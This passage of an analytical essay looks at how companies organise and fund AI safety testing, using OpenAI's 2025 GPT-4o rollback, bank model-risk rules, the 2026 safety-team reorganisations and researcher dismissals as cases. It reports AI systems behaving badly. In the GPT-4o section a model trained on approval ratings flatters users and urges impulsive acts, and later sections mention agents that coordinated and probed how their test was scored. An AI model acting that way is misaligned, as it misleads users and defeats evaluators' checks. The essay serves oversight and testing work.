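The overlap between the two lists would be as informative as their length. Suppose the insiders find 30 failures and the outsiders find 20, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 38 different failures. The outsiders found 12 of the insiders' 30, or 40%, so their 20 may be about 40% of all failures. That would put the total at around 50, including about 12 that neither group found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to miss the same subtle failures, which is quite likely.

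In this example, the outsiders find eight failures that the insiders missed. If the insiders had also found 18 of the outsiders' 20 failures, the outsiders would have added only two, and the retailer might reasonably spend their fee on something else.

One product would not be enough, because a single gifted tester could decide the result. With 20 products, if the two groups were equally good and there were no ties, the outsiders would outperform the insiders on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The researchers should also repeat the trial with the same people on a later version of each product. By then the insiders might be faster because they know the product better, or they might have stopped noticing its faults.

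## Who can delay a release, and to whom the testers report

Testers' authority over releases largely determines whether a product ships with a failure they have reported. A company can let them advise the people who decide, let them force a senior person to make the decision, or let them stop the launch themselves.

### Advice, forced decisions and stopped launches

Suppose that two days before a new version of the refund chatbot goes live, the retailer's testers discover that it sometimes shows one customer's address to another. Testers who can only advise send the product manager a note, and the launch goes ahead unless she acts on it. Testers who can force a decision send the note to a named executive, and the launch waits until he signs a statement that the company will fix, limit or accept the problem. Testers who can stop the launch hold the product back until they are satisfied or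 someone with the power to do so overrules them in writing.

Letting testers only advise takes the fewest resources. The product manager can weigh a finding against things the testers don't know, such as a contract that requires a launch by Friday. But if she ignores the finding, nobody else may ever hear of it.

A forced decision takes some of an executive's time and usually a day or two, but one identifiable person has then accepted the risk and will have to explain it if a customer's address gets out. If the notes come too often, say three a week, the executive will probably start signing them unread.

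Giving testers the power to stop a launch has the greatest drawbacks, because every false alarm delays the release. It can also damage their relations with the engineers, who may start showing them the product as late as possible. Testers also have a reason to overuse the power if the company blames them for failures they miss but not for sales lost to delays.

A rough calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose the retailer makes 50 releases a year, and five of them contain a serious failure. The testers correctly judge 80% of both the flawed and the sound releases, so they object to four flawed ones and nine sound ones. Each delay costs $40,000. A product manager who receives the objections as advice delays one flawed release and one sound one, while an executive who has to rule on them delays three of each.

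| What the testers can do | Flawed releases delayed, out of 5 | Sound releases delayed, out of 45 | Cost of delaying sound releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 1 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Force a decision | 3 | 3 | $120,000 |
| Stop the launch | 4 | 9 | $360,000 |

Moving from advice to forced decisions catches two more failures and adds $80,000 in needless delay, or $40,000 per failure. Letting the testers stop launches catches one more and adds another $240,000. The retailer should choose forced decisions if a serious failure costs it $100,000, and let the testers stop the launch if one costs $1 million.

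The result depends on how well the executive judges, which the retailer could learn only from experience. The false alarms are harder to avoid because most releases are sound. Even though the testers are right 80% of the time, nine of their thirteen objections are mistaken.

A company can also give testers more authority over some types of failure than others. The retailer might let them stop a launch over exposed addresses or dangerous advice, but have an executive settle disputes about late refunds.

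### OpenAI's GPT-4o release in April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for paying too much attention to short-term user feedback and did not mention its testers' doubts. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an outside commentary, calls the company's early explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had also criticised the first account, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

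The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing.

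OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new version, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of its release process.

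OpenAI's managers therefore had good test scores, happy users and a few uneasy experts when they decided to launch. The company writes "we decided" without naming the person or committee responsible. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

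Before this release, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. After the release, it promised to block launches over these problems, and over problems with reliability or personality, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery to the release process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates.

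These are sensible changes, and the promise to act on qualitative evidence is the most important. But OpenAI didn't explain who may invoke that promise or who settles a disagreement. A tester who feels uneasy about a later update has a better argument than her colleagues had in 2025, but she may not have any more authority to delay the release.

### What might have stopped it

A quality team that ran OpenAI's existing tests more carefully would still have passed the update, because none of them measured flattery. But the team could have turned the experts' unease into a new test, for example by writing 100 conversations in which a user announces a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and running them on both versions. If the old version endorsed the plan 10% of the time and the new one 30%, the team would have had about a 95% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.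 With a model judge and a person to check its verdicts, the test would take roughly a day.

A red team might have found the flattery, but only if OpenAI had asked it to look at ordinary use. The company was already running internal and external red-team exercises for its most advanced models and for risky new products, but it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

There is a good case for distributed roles here. OpenAI already employed people who studied emotional reliance, and it could have required their opinion before changing the model's personality. They would have been more likely than general testers to recognise what "slightly off" meant.

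Changing the testers' authority might have made less difference than it seems. The people who approved the launch had already weighed the unease, so forcing a decision would have helped only if someone with different priorities had made it. The power to stop the launch would have helped only if a tester had been willing to use it because of a feeling, despite good scores and happy users, and most people probably wouldn't be.

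Letting testers briefly delay a release looks more promising. If any two expert testers could have delayed the update by three working days without asking permission, they would have had time to write the 100 conversations. OpenAI mentions no deadline that required a Thursday release, and it spent about five days releasing the update and then rolling it back.

This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in six is bad and the testers always feel uneasy about the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about 20% of the good ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 50% chance of being bad. If they feel uneasy about 80% of the good ones, the chance is only 20%. A company could find out which case is closer to its own by having testers write down their impressions before every launch and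 comparing them with how the updates turned out.

### Effective challenge in American banks

Bank supervisors in the United States faced a similar problem years before ChatGPT. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much an investment is worth and how much capital to hold. The people who build a model tend to trust it, and those who profit from it have little reason to question it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

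The regulators thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers work separately from the developers and when pay and company culture reward them for objecting. Competence means enough technical knowledge to criticise the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior managers.

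OpenAI's expert testers were competent. They were experienced model designers and noticed something the measurements didn't show. OpenAI hasn't said enough about their pay or their managers for outsiders to judge their incentives. The testers had too little influence, because the company heard their concerns and launched anyway.

The regulators' definition also shows why a rule that lets testers stop a launch may not be enough. An intern given that power might never dare to use it, particularly where managers pressure testers, as some did in the Chinese interview study. Testers also need stature and senior support, which take longer to establish than a rule.

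The 2011 guidance expressed doubts about relying on a model's users to challenge it. Users may not bother if the model hardly affects their results, or if they expect a change to hurt their business or take too much effort. They also tend to question the parts that affect their own pay, and are less likely to object to a mistake that benefits them. At the retailer, a support manager whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly would complain if the chatbot passed too many customers to her staff. She would be less likely to ask whether it was closing cases by giving wrong answers. Distributed roles have the same weakness, because much of the challenge comes from people with targets of their own.

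The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued together. The three agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still covers effective challenge, but more briefly. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. The regulators dropped their earlier remarks about pay and culture. They now say that a review's quality depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff, although they still warn about conflicts of interest between developers and reviewers who answer to different managers.

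They also accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before its review is complete. In that case, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Similarly, if testers object to a launch, the retailer could release the chatbot on Thursday to answer questions about refunds, but not let it issue them until the testers have finished.

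However, the new guidance does not cover the retailer's kind of product, even when a bank builds it. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to work out suitable controls under their own risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, says the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. Regulators will not criticize a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

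An AI company can therefore borrow effective challenge as a good idea, but no longer as a model of strict regulation. The regulators based it on years of supervising banks and hearing from the industry, not on a comparison of banks with and without it.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

Testers with a formal right to object still have a manager who sets their pay and chooses their next project. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Google both moved some of their safety staff within the organisation.

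In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese and made her vice-president of research and safety. She had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. In a memo that Zeff quotes in Wired, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

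The GPT-4o case supports his argument. The trouble began when the company added the reward for thumbs-up ratings, some time before the expert testers tried the finished model. Someone responsible for safety who took part in the training discussions might have asked what a model would learn from being rewarded for pleasing people. By the week of the launch, changing the training would have meant a long delay. As releases become more frequent, a separate team that sees only finished models will have even less time to examine each one.

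The main worry is that the safety teams' objections to a new model go up to Chen, the executive responsible for the research that produced it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical commentary, points out that the teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen may well take their objections seriously, but he has to weigh them against his other goals, and staff who know those goals may soften what they tell him. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead once before in the previous two years.

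The merger probably gives safety staff more influence over training and less separation from the people they challenge. Which matters more for effective challenge depends partly on whether staff can still take a disagreement to someone other than Glaese and Chen. They might have been able to take it to a committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In 2025 a spokesperson said the company had consolidated "all governance" under the group, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The group still existed in October 2026, but it can help only if it hears about the dispute before launch.

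A second change concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

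The two sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff, but disagree about whether what remains is still a team. A biologist who leads the biological work can probably judge a finding about a virus better than a general risk assessor can, and she may have more authority with the researchers whose model she is questioning. The argument for distributed roles is much the same.

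Constantin is concerned that no single team now has a complete view. The Hugging Face break-in shows why that could matter. It was a cybersecurity incident, but the agents also coordinated among themselves and seemed to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Three subject leads might each examine one part of such a case and leave someone else to connect the parts. According to OpenAI, that person is Jain, to whom all three report. She can do this only if she has the time and staff to do more than collect three separate reports.

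OpenAI also lost several senior safety staff around this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the head of ethics, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of AI safety teams. They may have left for many reasons, but their successors, even if just as capable, have to earn senior managers' trust while releases continue, and much of a safety team's influence comes from that trust.

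### Google's responsibility team

Google, by contrast, decided in August to move its testers further from the people who build its models, transferring a responsibility team of about 90 from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says the transfer is part of a wider reorganisation planned for early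 September.

Google had chosen the opposite two years earlier. *Building for our AI future* announced in 2024 that the company was moving its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google expected the wider changes to make responsibility and accountability clearer at every level. Chen gave a similar reason for OpenAI's merger.

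There is also a reasonable case for the 2026 move. Global affairs doesn't build Gemini, so its managers have less personal stake in any launch date. They also deal with governments, which increasingly want to know how companies test for biological and chemical risks. If the testers work in the same department, a worrying result may sooner reach the people who must answer to regulators.

The objection is that these managers have their own stake in the findings. A department that persuades governments to trust Google may not welcome a written finding that the company's chatbot harms vulnerable users. The testers could also have trouble getting early versions of a model, or learning about a planned feature before the engineers have finished it. They would then work less closely with the engineers and be no freer to criticise the company.

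Critics have raised concerns about testers' independence both when a company moved them closer to the builders and when it moved them away. Both concerns are reasonable. A company choosing a reporting line should ask how a serious finding would affect the new manager's own goals.

No data yet show whether OpenAI's or Google's arrangement works better. Useful evidence would include the share of serious findings that engineers fix before launch, the number of launches that testers delay and how long managers take to rule on an objection, each measured for a year before and a year after the change. Even then, a rise in unresolved findings at OpenAI would be hard to attribute to one cause, because the company changed its leadership, sped up its releases and dealt with the Hugging Face break-in within a few months.

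### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later the three denied this in an open letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

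*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both accounts. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but it did not describe the violations in more detail.

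Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

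Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI punished the researchers for their views or enforced a fair rule. Both sides agree that the dispute involved information, but that is consistent with either explanation. Safety researchers handle details that could help an attacker or a competitor, and a company that could never dismiss anyone for careless sharing would soon give its testers less access. But a company could easily use an accusation of mishandling information to remove a troublesome researcher whose job requires talking to outsiders.

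Employees could have good reason to fear speaking, whichever account is right. Suppose another OpenAI researcher has a transcript that METR ought to see. She knows that the company dismissed three colleagues over sensitive information, but not exactly what they shared or which rule they broke. Her safest course is to send nothing. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish the details, but it could still tell its staff precisely what they may share.

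The dismissals do not show that people at OpenAI have stopped raising concerns. The researchers' letter records what three people feared soon after losing their jobs. An anonymous survey of the remaining safety staff, run by someone outside the company and repeated a few months later, would be more informative. Counting reported concerns would be less reliable, since the number could fall because people are frightened or because the models have improved.

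A smaller company can settle some of this before any dispute. The retailer could give its testers a one-page list of what they may share with an outside red team, and name someone to decide unclear cases within a day. It could also require someone outside the product department to approve the dismissal of any tester who has a serious finding still open. An underperforming tester might then file a finding to protect her job, so the approver would need to review the finding as well as the tester. That might take a few days, but the delay is worthwhile if it stops a product manager from dismissing a tester for holding up a launch.

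## Why assigned time and money matter more than goodwill

Even a tester with a secure job and the right to delay a launch needs time to look for failures. If a company relies on goodwill, asking everyone to keep risks in mind and trusting conscientious employees to find the time, those employees bear the burden while the company gets most of the benefit.

### Who pays for a week of looking

Suppose an engineer at the invented retailer wants to spend a week looking for failures in the refund chatbot. At $100 an hour, her forty hours would cost the retailer $4,000. The chatbot has a 5% chance of containing a failure that would cost $2 million, and she would catch it half the time. On average, the week would save 5% × 50% × $2 million, or $50,000, more than twelve times its cost. The search would still break even if the chance of such a failure were only 0.4%.

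The engineer's own position is much worse. The new returns page she was supposed to finish by Friday will now be a week late. She has a 2.5% chance of finding the failure, so 39 times out of 40 she will have nothing to show for the delay. Even if she finds it, she may get little credit, because once her colleagues fix it before launch, nobody can prove that it would have cost $2 million. Meanwhile, the engineer at the next desk has delivered a page that everyone can see.

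A public-spirited engineer might miss a deadline once or twice to search for the failure, but hardly anyone would do it forty times. The retailer could offer a prize for finding it. If each missed deadline costs the engineer $1,000 of her bonus, the prize would have to be $40,000 for her to break even on average. The retailer could afford that, since it would pay out only once in forty weeks of searching. But moving her deadline is simpler, because a prize that large would tempt testers to exaggerate what they found, and most of them would still lose money in a typical year.

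If the week spent on the search delays the launch, and the delay costs the retailer $40,000, the net gain from the search falls from $46,000 to $6,000. If a manager schedules that week from the start, while other people are still building the product, it need not delay anything. The engineer can't arrange this herself, however conscientious she is, because she doesn't set the timetable.

The calculation also assumes that somebody fixes what she finds. If engineers fix only half of such failures, the week is worth $25,000. A company that searched forty products for a week each would expect about one such finding. If the repair costs $30,000, that averages $750 per search, but one team has to pay all of it in one quarter, and its manager may well decide that the failure isn't serious enough to fix. The company could keep $30,000 in a central fund so that the expense doesn't influence the manager's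 judgment.

### What people who do the work reported

Most research on this problem concerns "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". Both terms cover more than adversarial thinking, including tests for unfair bias, explanations of a model's decisions and documentation. But the incentives are similar, because both kinds of work take time now and their benefit is a harm that doesn't occur.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven volunteered their time on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Most interviewees found it hard to explain what their work had achieved and said companies had no measure that captured it.

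The volunteers did get results. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. Some volunteers had risked their chances of promotion by doing this work. Some interviewees had left their organisations by the time Rakova and colleagues submitted their paper, about a year after the interviews.

Better evidence against relying on goodwill comes from companies where it was common. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They generally described the engineers and product managers they dealt with as agreeable. A former employee of a large company recalled that "no one was antagonistic to it", but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch.

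Ali and colleagues found that performance metrics and reorganisations also hindered ethics work. Companies judged teams on metrics such as revenue or monthly users, so an ethics specialist who wanted to slow a product down had to show that not doing so would lose more money. An intern whose team had to make that case said he never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months. Specialists with no formal authority depend on knowing whom to ask for a favour, and a reorganisation can suddenly end those relationships.

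One man had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected that if something went wrong near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. He thought companies put that pressure on people too junior to make the decision. A woman of colour said that those most invested in the work often came from marginalised groups, and other interviewees thought such people took greater risks by speaking up.

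Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it raises doubts about any plan that relies on product teams to call in the specialists.

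This work can end up with the people least able to refuse it, even when nobody opposes it. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports how 27 AI engineers and other developers saw their responsibility for harm. One said of responsible AI, "I don't have time allocated during my normal week," and added that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Some teams passed their unfinished ethics forms to contractors. A researcher who spoke to customers thought it might be useful for someone like him to fill in the ethics assessment, but engineers usually did it and it was not his role.

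Widder (2024) drew on 75 interviews for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* and often asked people which parts of their work they found a chore. The most common answer was the paperwork for releasing a system, including ethics questionnaires. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked through these steps for one product, and her team then left them to her every time. The two papers both report someone calling release tasks a "trap", so they seem to share some interviews and should not count as fully separate evidence.

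Lack of time also affects what people are willing to mention. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had 16 people from four existing teams, three at companies and one made up of activists, play a card game about how AI products might go wrong. They then interviewed 15 of the players about how such discussions usually went. Players could talk about unlikely harms in the game, but some said that at work, engineers dismissed a concern as an edge case that would never happen, or colleagues might see the discussion as "a big chunk of time without a great ROI" (return on investment).

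Managers could discourage people kindly. One participant recalled a manager saying, "I'm trying to make your life easier, we don't need to do this." The manager may have meant it, but in June 2026 a warning that Claude might send the police a false murder tip would also have sounded like an edge case.

### What has changed since 2023

These interviews are several years old, and companies have since hired more people to do this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them, from the earliest to those of 2025, reported that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

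The review is not fully independent of Rakova's study, which is one of the 161 it covers. Interviewees may also be more willing to talk about what they lack than about what they have. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which might have made them less critical of large companies, but this finding is not flattering to their employer.

The review also corrects parts of the older picture. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, routine tests for unfair bias and internal rules that teams have to follow. In a study that Deng and colleagues cite, a researcher spoke to the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Rakova's figure of eleven volunteers out of 26 is therefore probably too high for a large company today. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) likewise notes that this work is now a formal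 task for many employees, although research still finds that fast-moving, profit-driven workplaces discourage them from doing it well.

A company may now put adversarial thinking in someone's job description and still not give them time for it. In many of the studies, specialists had to work within timetables and budgets set by the product team, and had time only for superficial checks. Start-ups did worse than large companies. Deng and colleagues want companies to assign explicit responsibility, staff and a route for raising concerns, because the work otherwise risks being "dependent on individual goodwill".

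Most of the 161 studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and only two of them ran a controlled experiment. The studies explain well why people without protected time do less of this work, but they don't establish how many more failures a team would find with forty hours instead of four.

A company would have trouble finding this out for itself. If it gave the week of searching to twenty of its forty teams, the invented figures above imply that those twenty would together find, on average, half of one $2 million failure, so the comparison would have to count smaller failures or run for years. The company faces the engineer's difficulty on a larger scale, which helps explain why a manager who wants to cut the hours is seldom shown convincing figures for keeping them.

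### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Even a public promise from the top of a company may not produce the resources. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The researchers needed computing power as much as salaries, because this kind of research consists largely of training and testing models.

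OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that run AI models, even though its total never came close to the promised 20% of computing power, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (May 2024). By the time the article appeared, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, August 2024).

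The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. Both reports rely on sources inside or close to the company, and some of these sources may be the same. Still, nobody seems to have produced figures showing that the team received close to a fifth.

OpenAI disputes that it promised the 20% to one team. In a 2024 letter to American senators, it said it had committed the computing power to safety work across the company over several years. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the new team and promised the computing power in the same sentence. According to one of Fortune's sources, as Quartz reported, OpenAI also never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years.

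A company could keep such a pledge exactly while safety research became a very small part of what it does. Suppose it can do 100 units of computing a year when it makes the pledge. The team gets 20 units a year under one reading and 5 under the other. If the company's capacity doubles annually, it will have 800 units in the fourth year, and the team's share will be 2.5% or 0.6%.

A more useful promise would state an amount for each quarter, let the head of the team spend it without asking permission, and require the company to report any shortfall to its board. The retailer can do the same with hours. A promise of "time for testing" is easy to take back, but a manager would at least have to cancel something to take back "forty hours for Priya in the second week of March."

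### Safety staff who depend on the programme they check

The source of the money matters as well as the amount. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off during the launch and damaged the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

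The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA, the American space agency, lacked a system of checks and balances and an independent safety programme, as PBS (2003) reported. A lack of safety staff was not the reason. In chapter 7 of its report, the board wrote that it had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. NASA had had seventeen years to correct the problems identified after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when an inquiry criticised a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left short of resources, people, independence and authority.

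In 2003, the space shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that cost and schedule could therefore influence their judgment without anyone intending it. The programme was under intense pressure to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date, which the board called an artificial requirement. The safety staff also could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they could only approve the engineers' work or argue against colleagues who nearly always had more information. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but did little to challenge the reasoning.

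The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, fund it directly from headquarters and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also wanted the safety office at headquarters to have its own resources and control the shuttle's safety staff.

The same funding problem could arise with the retailer's chatbot, although a chatbot differs from a spacecraft and warnings always look clearer after a disaster than they did beforehand. If the product manager pays for testing out of the chatbot's budget and the project runs late, she will already have spent most of the money on building. Testing is what she can still cut, even if she wants a good product. The retailer could get more testing for the same sum by having its finance director fund it.

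### What a company has to provide

Explicit resourcing means providing six things: a named person, protected time, access, computing power, money for fixes, and credit in performance reviews. The European Commission already asks some AI companies to provide some of these. In July 2025, it published a Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

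Measure 8.2 is in the Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The chapter does not apply to the retailer, but it may apply to the company that supplies the retailer's model. Under the measure, a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of resources to the people the company identifies under Measure 8.1 as responsible for managing these risks. The resources must be appropriate to the risks. The table compares the four kinds of resources the measure lists with what the retailer's engineer would need.

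| Resource | For the refund chatbot | In Measure 8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | One engineer and a deputy, by name | Covers human resources, but leaves responsibilities to Measure 8.1 |
| Protected time | Forty hours before each major release, which the product manager can't reassign | Only as part of human resources, with no number of hours |
| Access | A test copy connected to a dummy payment system, plus transcripts and complaints | Covers access to information and knowledge |
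| Computing power | $500 for 3,000 test conversations and a model to judge them | Covers computational resources |
| Money for fixes | $30,000 held outside the product's budget | Covers financial resources, but does not mention fixes |
| Credit in performance reviews | A manager who assesses the search even when it finds nothing | Not included |

Most of these resources are of little use alone. An engineer with forty free hours but no access to transcripts will spend those hours guessing. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents last summer had time and skill, but started with a small fraction of the records they needed. An engineer who has everything except money for fixes can write an excellent report, but the failure will stay in the product.

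Companies are most likely to go wrong in how they give credit. If 39 searches in 40 find no serious failure, a manager who rewards findings will mostly be rewarding luck. The manager could instead judge an engineer's work by what she tried, whether she followed up odd results and whether a colleague could repeat her tests from her notes. Some evidence suggests that credit changes behaviour. Deng and colleagues report that some companies have made good documentation of their model tests part of employees' performance targets, and that this has kept people doing a laborious task they used to do only if they felt like it.

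Measure 8.2 doesn't mention credit, though the next measure in the Code, on risk culture, mentions incentives. The main weakness of Measure 8.2 is that it sets no share or minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so a company could give its risk team 1% of its computing power and call that appropriate. But the measure does make senior management responsible for the allocation. A signatory that kept refusing its risk team's requests for chips might have to explain to the Commission why the team already had enough, which no regulator asked OpenAI's leaders to do in 2023.

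### Funded teams that still change nothing

Sceptics can point to cases where companies ignored people they had paid to look for problems. OpenAI employed the experts who felt uneasy about GPT-4o, gave them time to try it, and released it anyway. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One such recommendation in a whole career would be enough to count, so the figure sounds worse than it is. Still, it shows that funding this work doesn't oblige anyone to act on the findings.

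Funded work can also become a formality. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with American employers' response to anti-discrimination laws, as described in earlier legal research. The employers set up personnel procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of diligence even where practices had hardly changed. An AI company could similarly set up a department with committees and templates, and point to it after an accident.

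People who review AI products also fear that the process will become a ritual, but many of them blame a lack of resources. Reviewers who get two days to assess a model just fill in the form. A company that suspects this has happened should therefore check how much time its reviewers get before it abolishes the process. If they had enough time and their findings still never changed a product, something other than time is the problem.

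Funding specialists may also make everyone else less attentive. One participant in *Power and Play* said that ethical questions were not his job because "we have people that do that". Some of his colleagues considered this attitude a serious problem. This is a drawback of making specialists responsible, but a company can limit it by giving other employees small, specific duties too.

The most interesting objection is that motivated people find problems no budget would have paid anyone to look for. Widder and Nafus spoke to an engineer whose team had been asked to build a system that tracked "objects" in a clothing factory. She looked through the customer's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would in effect report them for taking a break. Her team quietly gave the project a low priority until the customer went away.

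A test plan for an object tracker would probably not have included that question, and she found the answer because she cared about the people in the videos. The experiments on sincere dissenters suggest that people like her are also better at making their colleagues think. But her employer seems to have learned nothing from what she found. She had no recognised way to raise the problem, so another team could have accepted the same job the following month.

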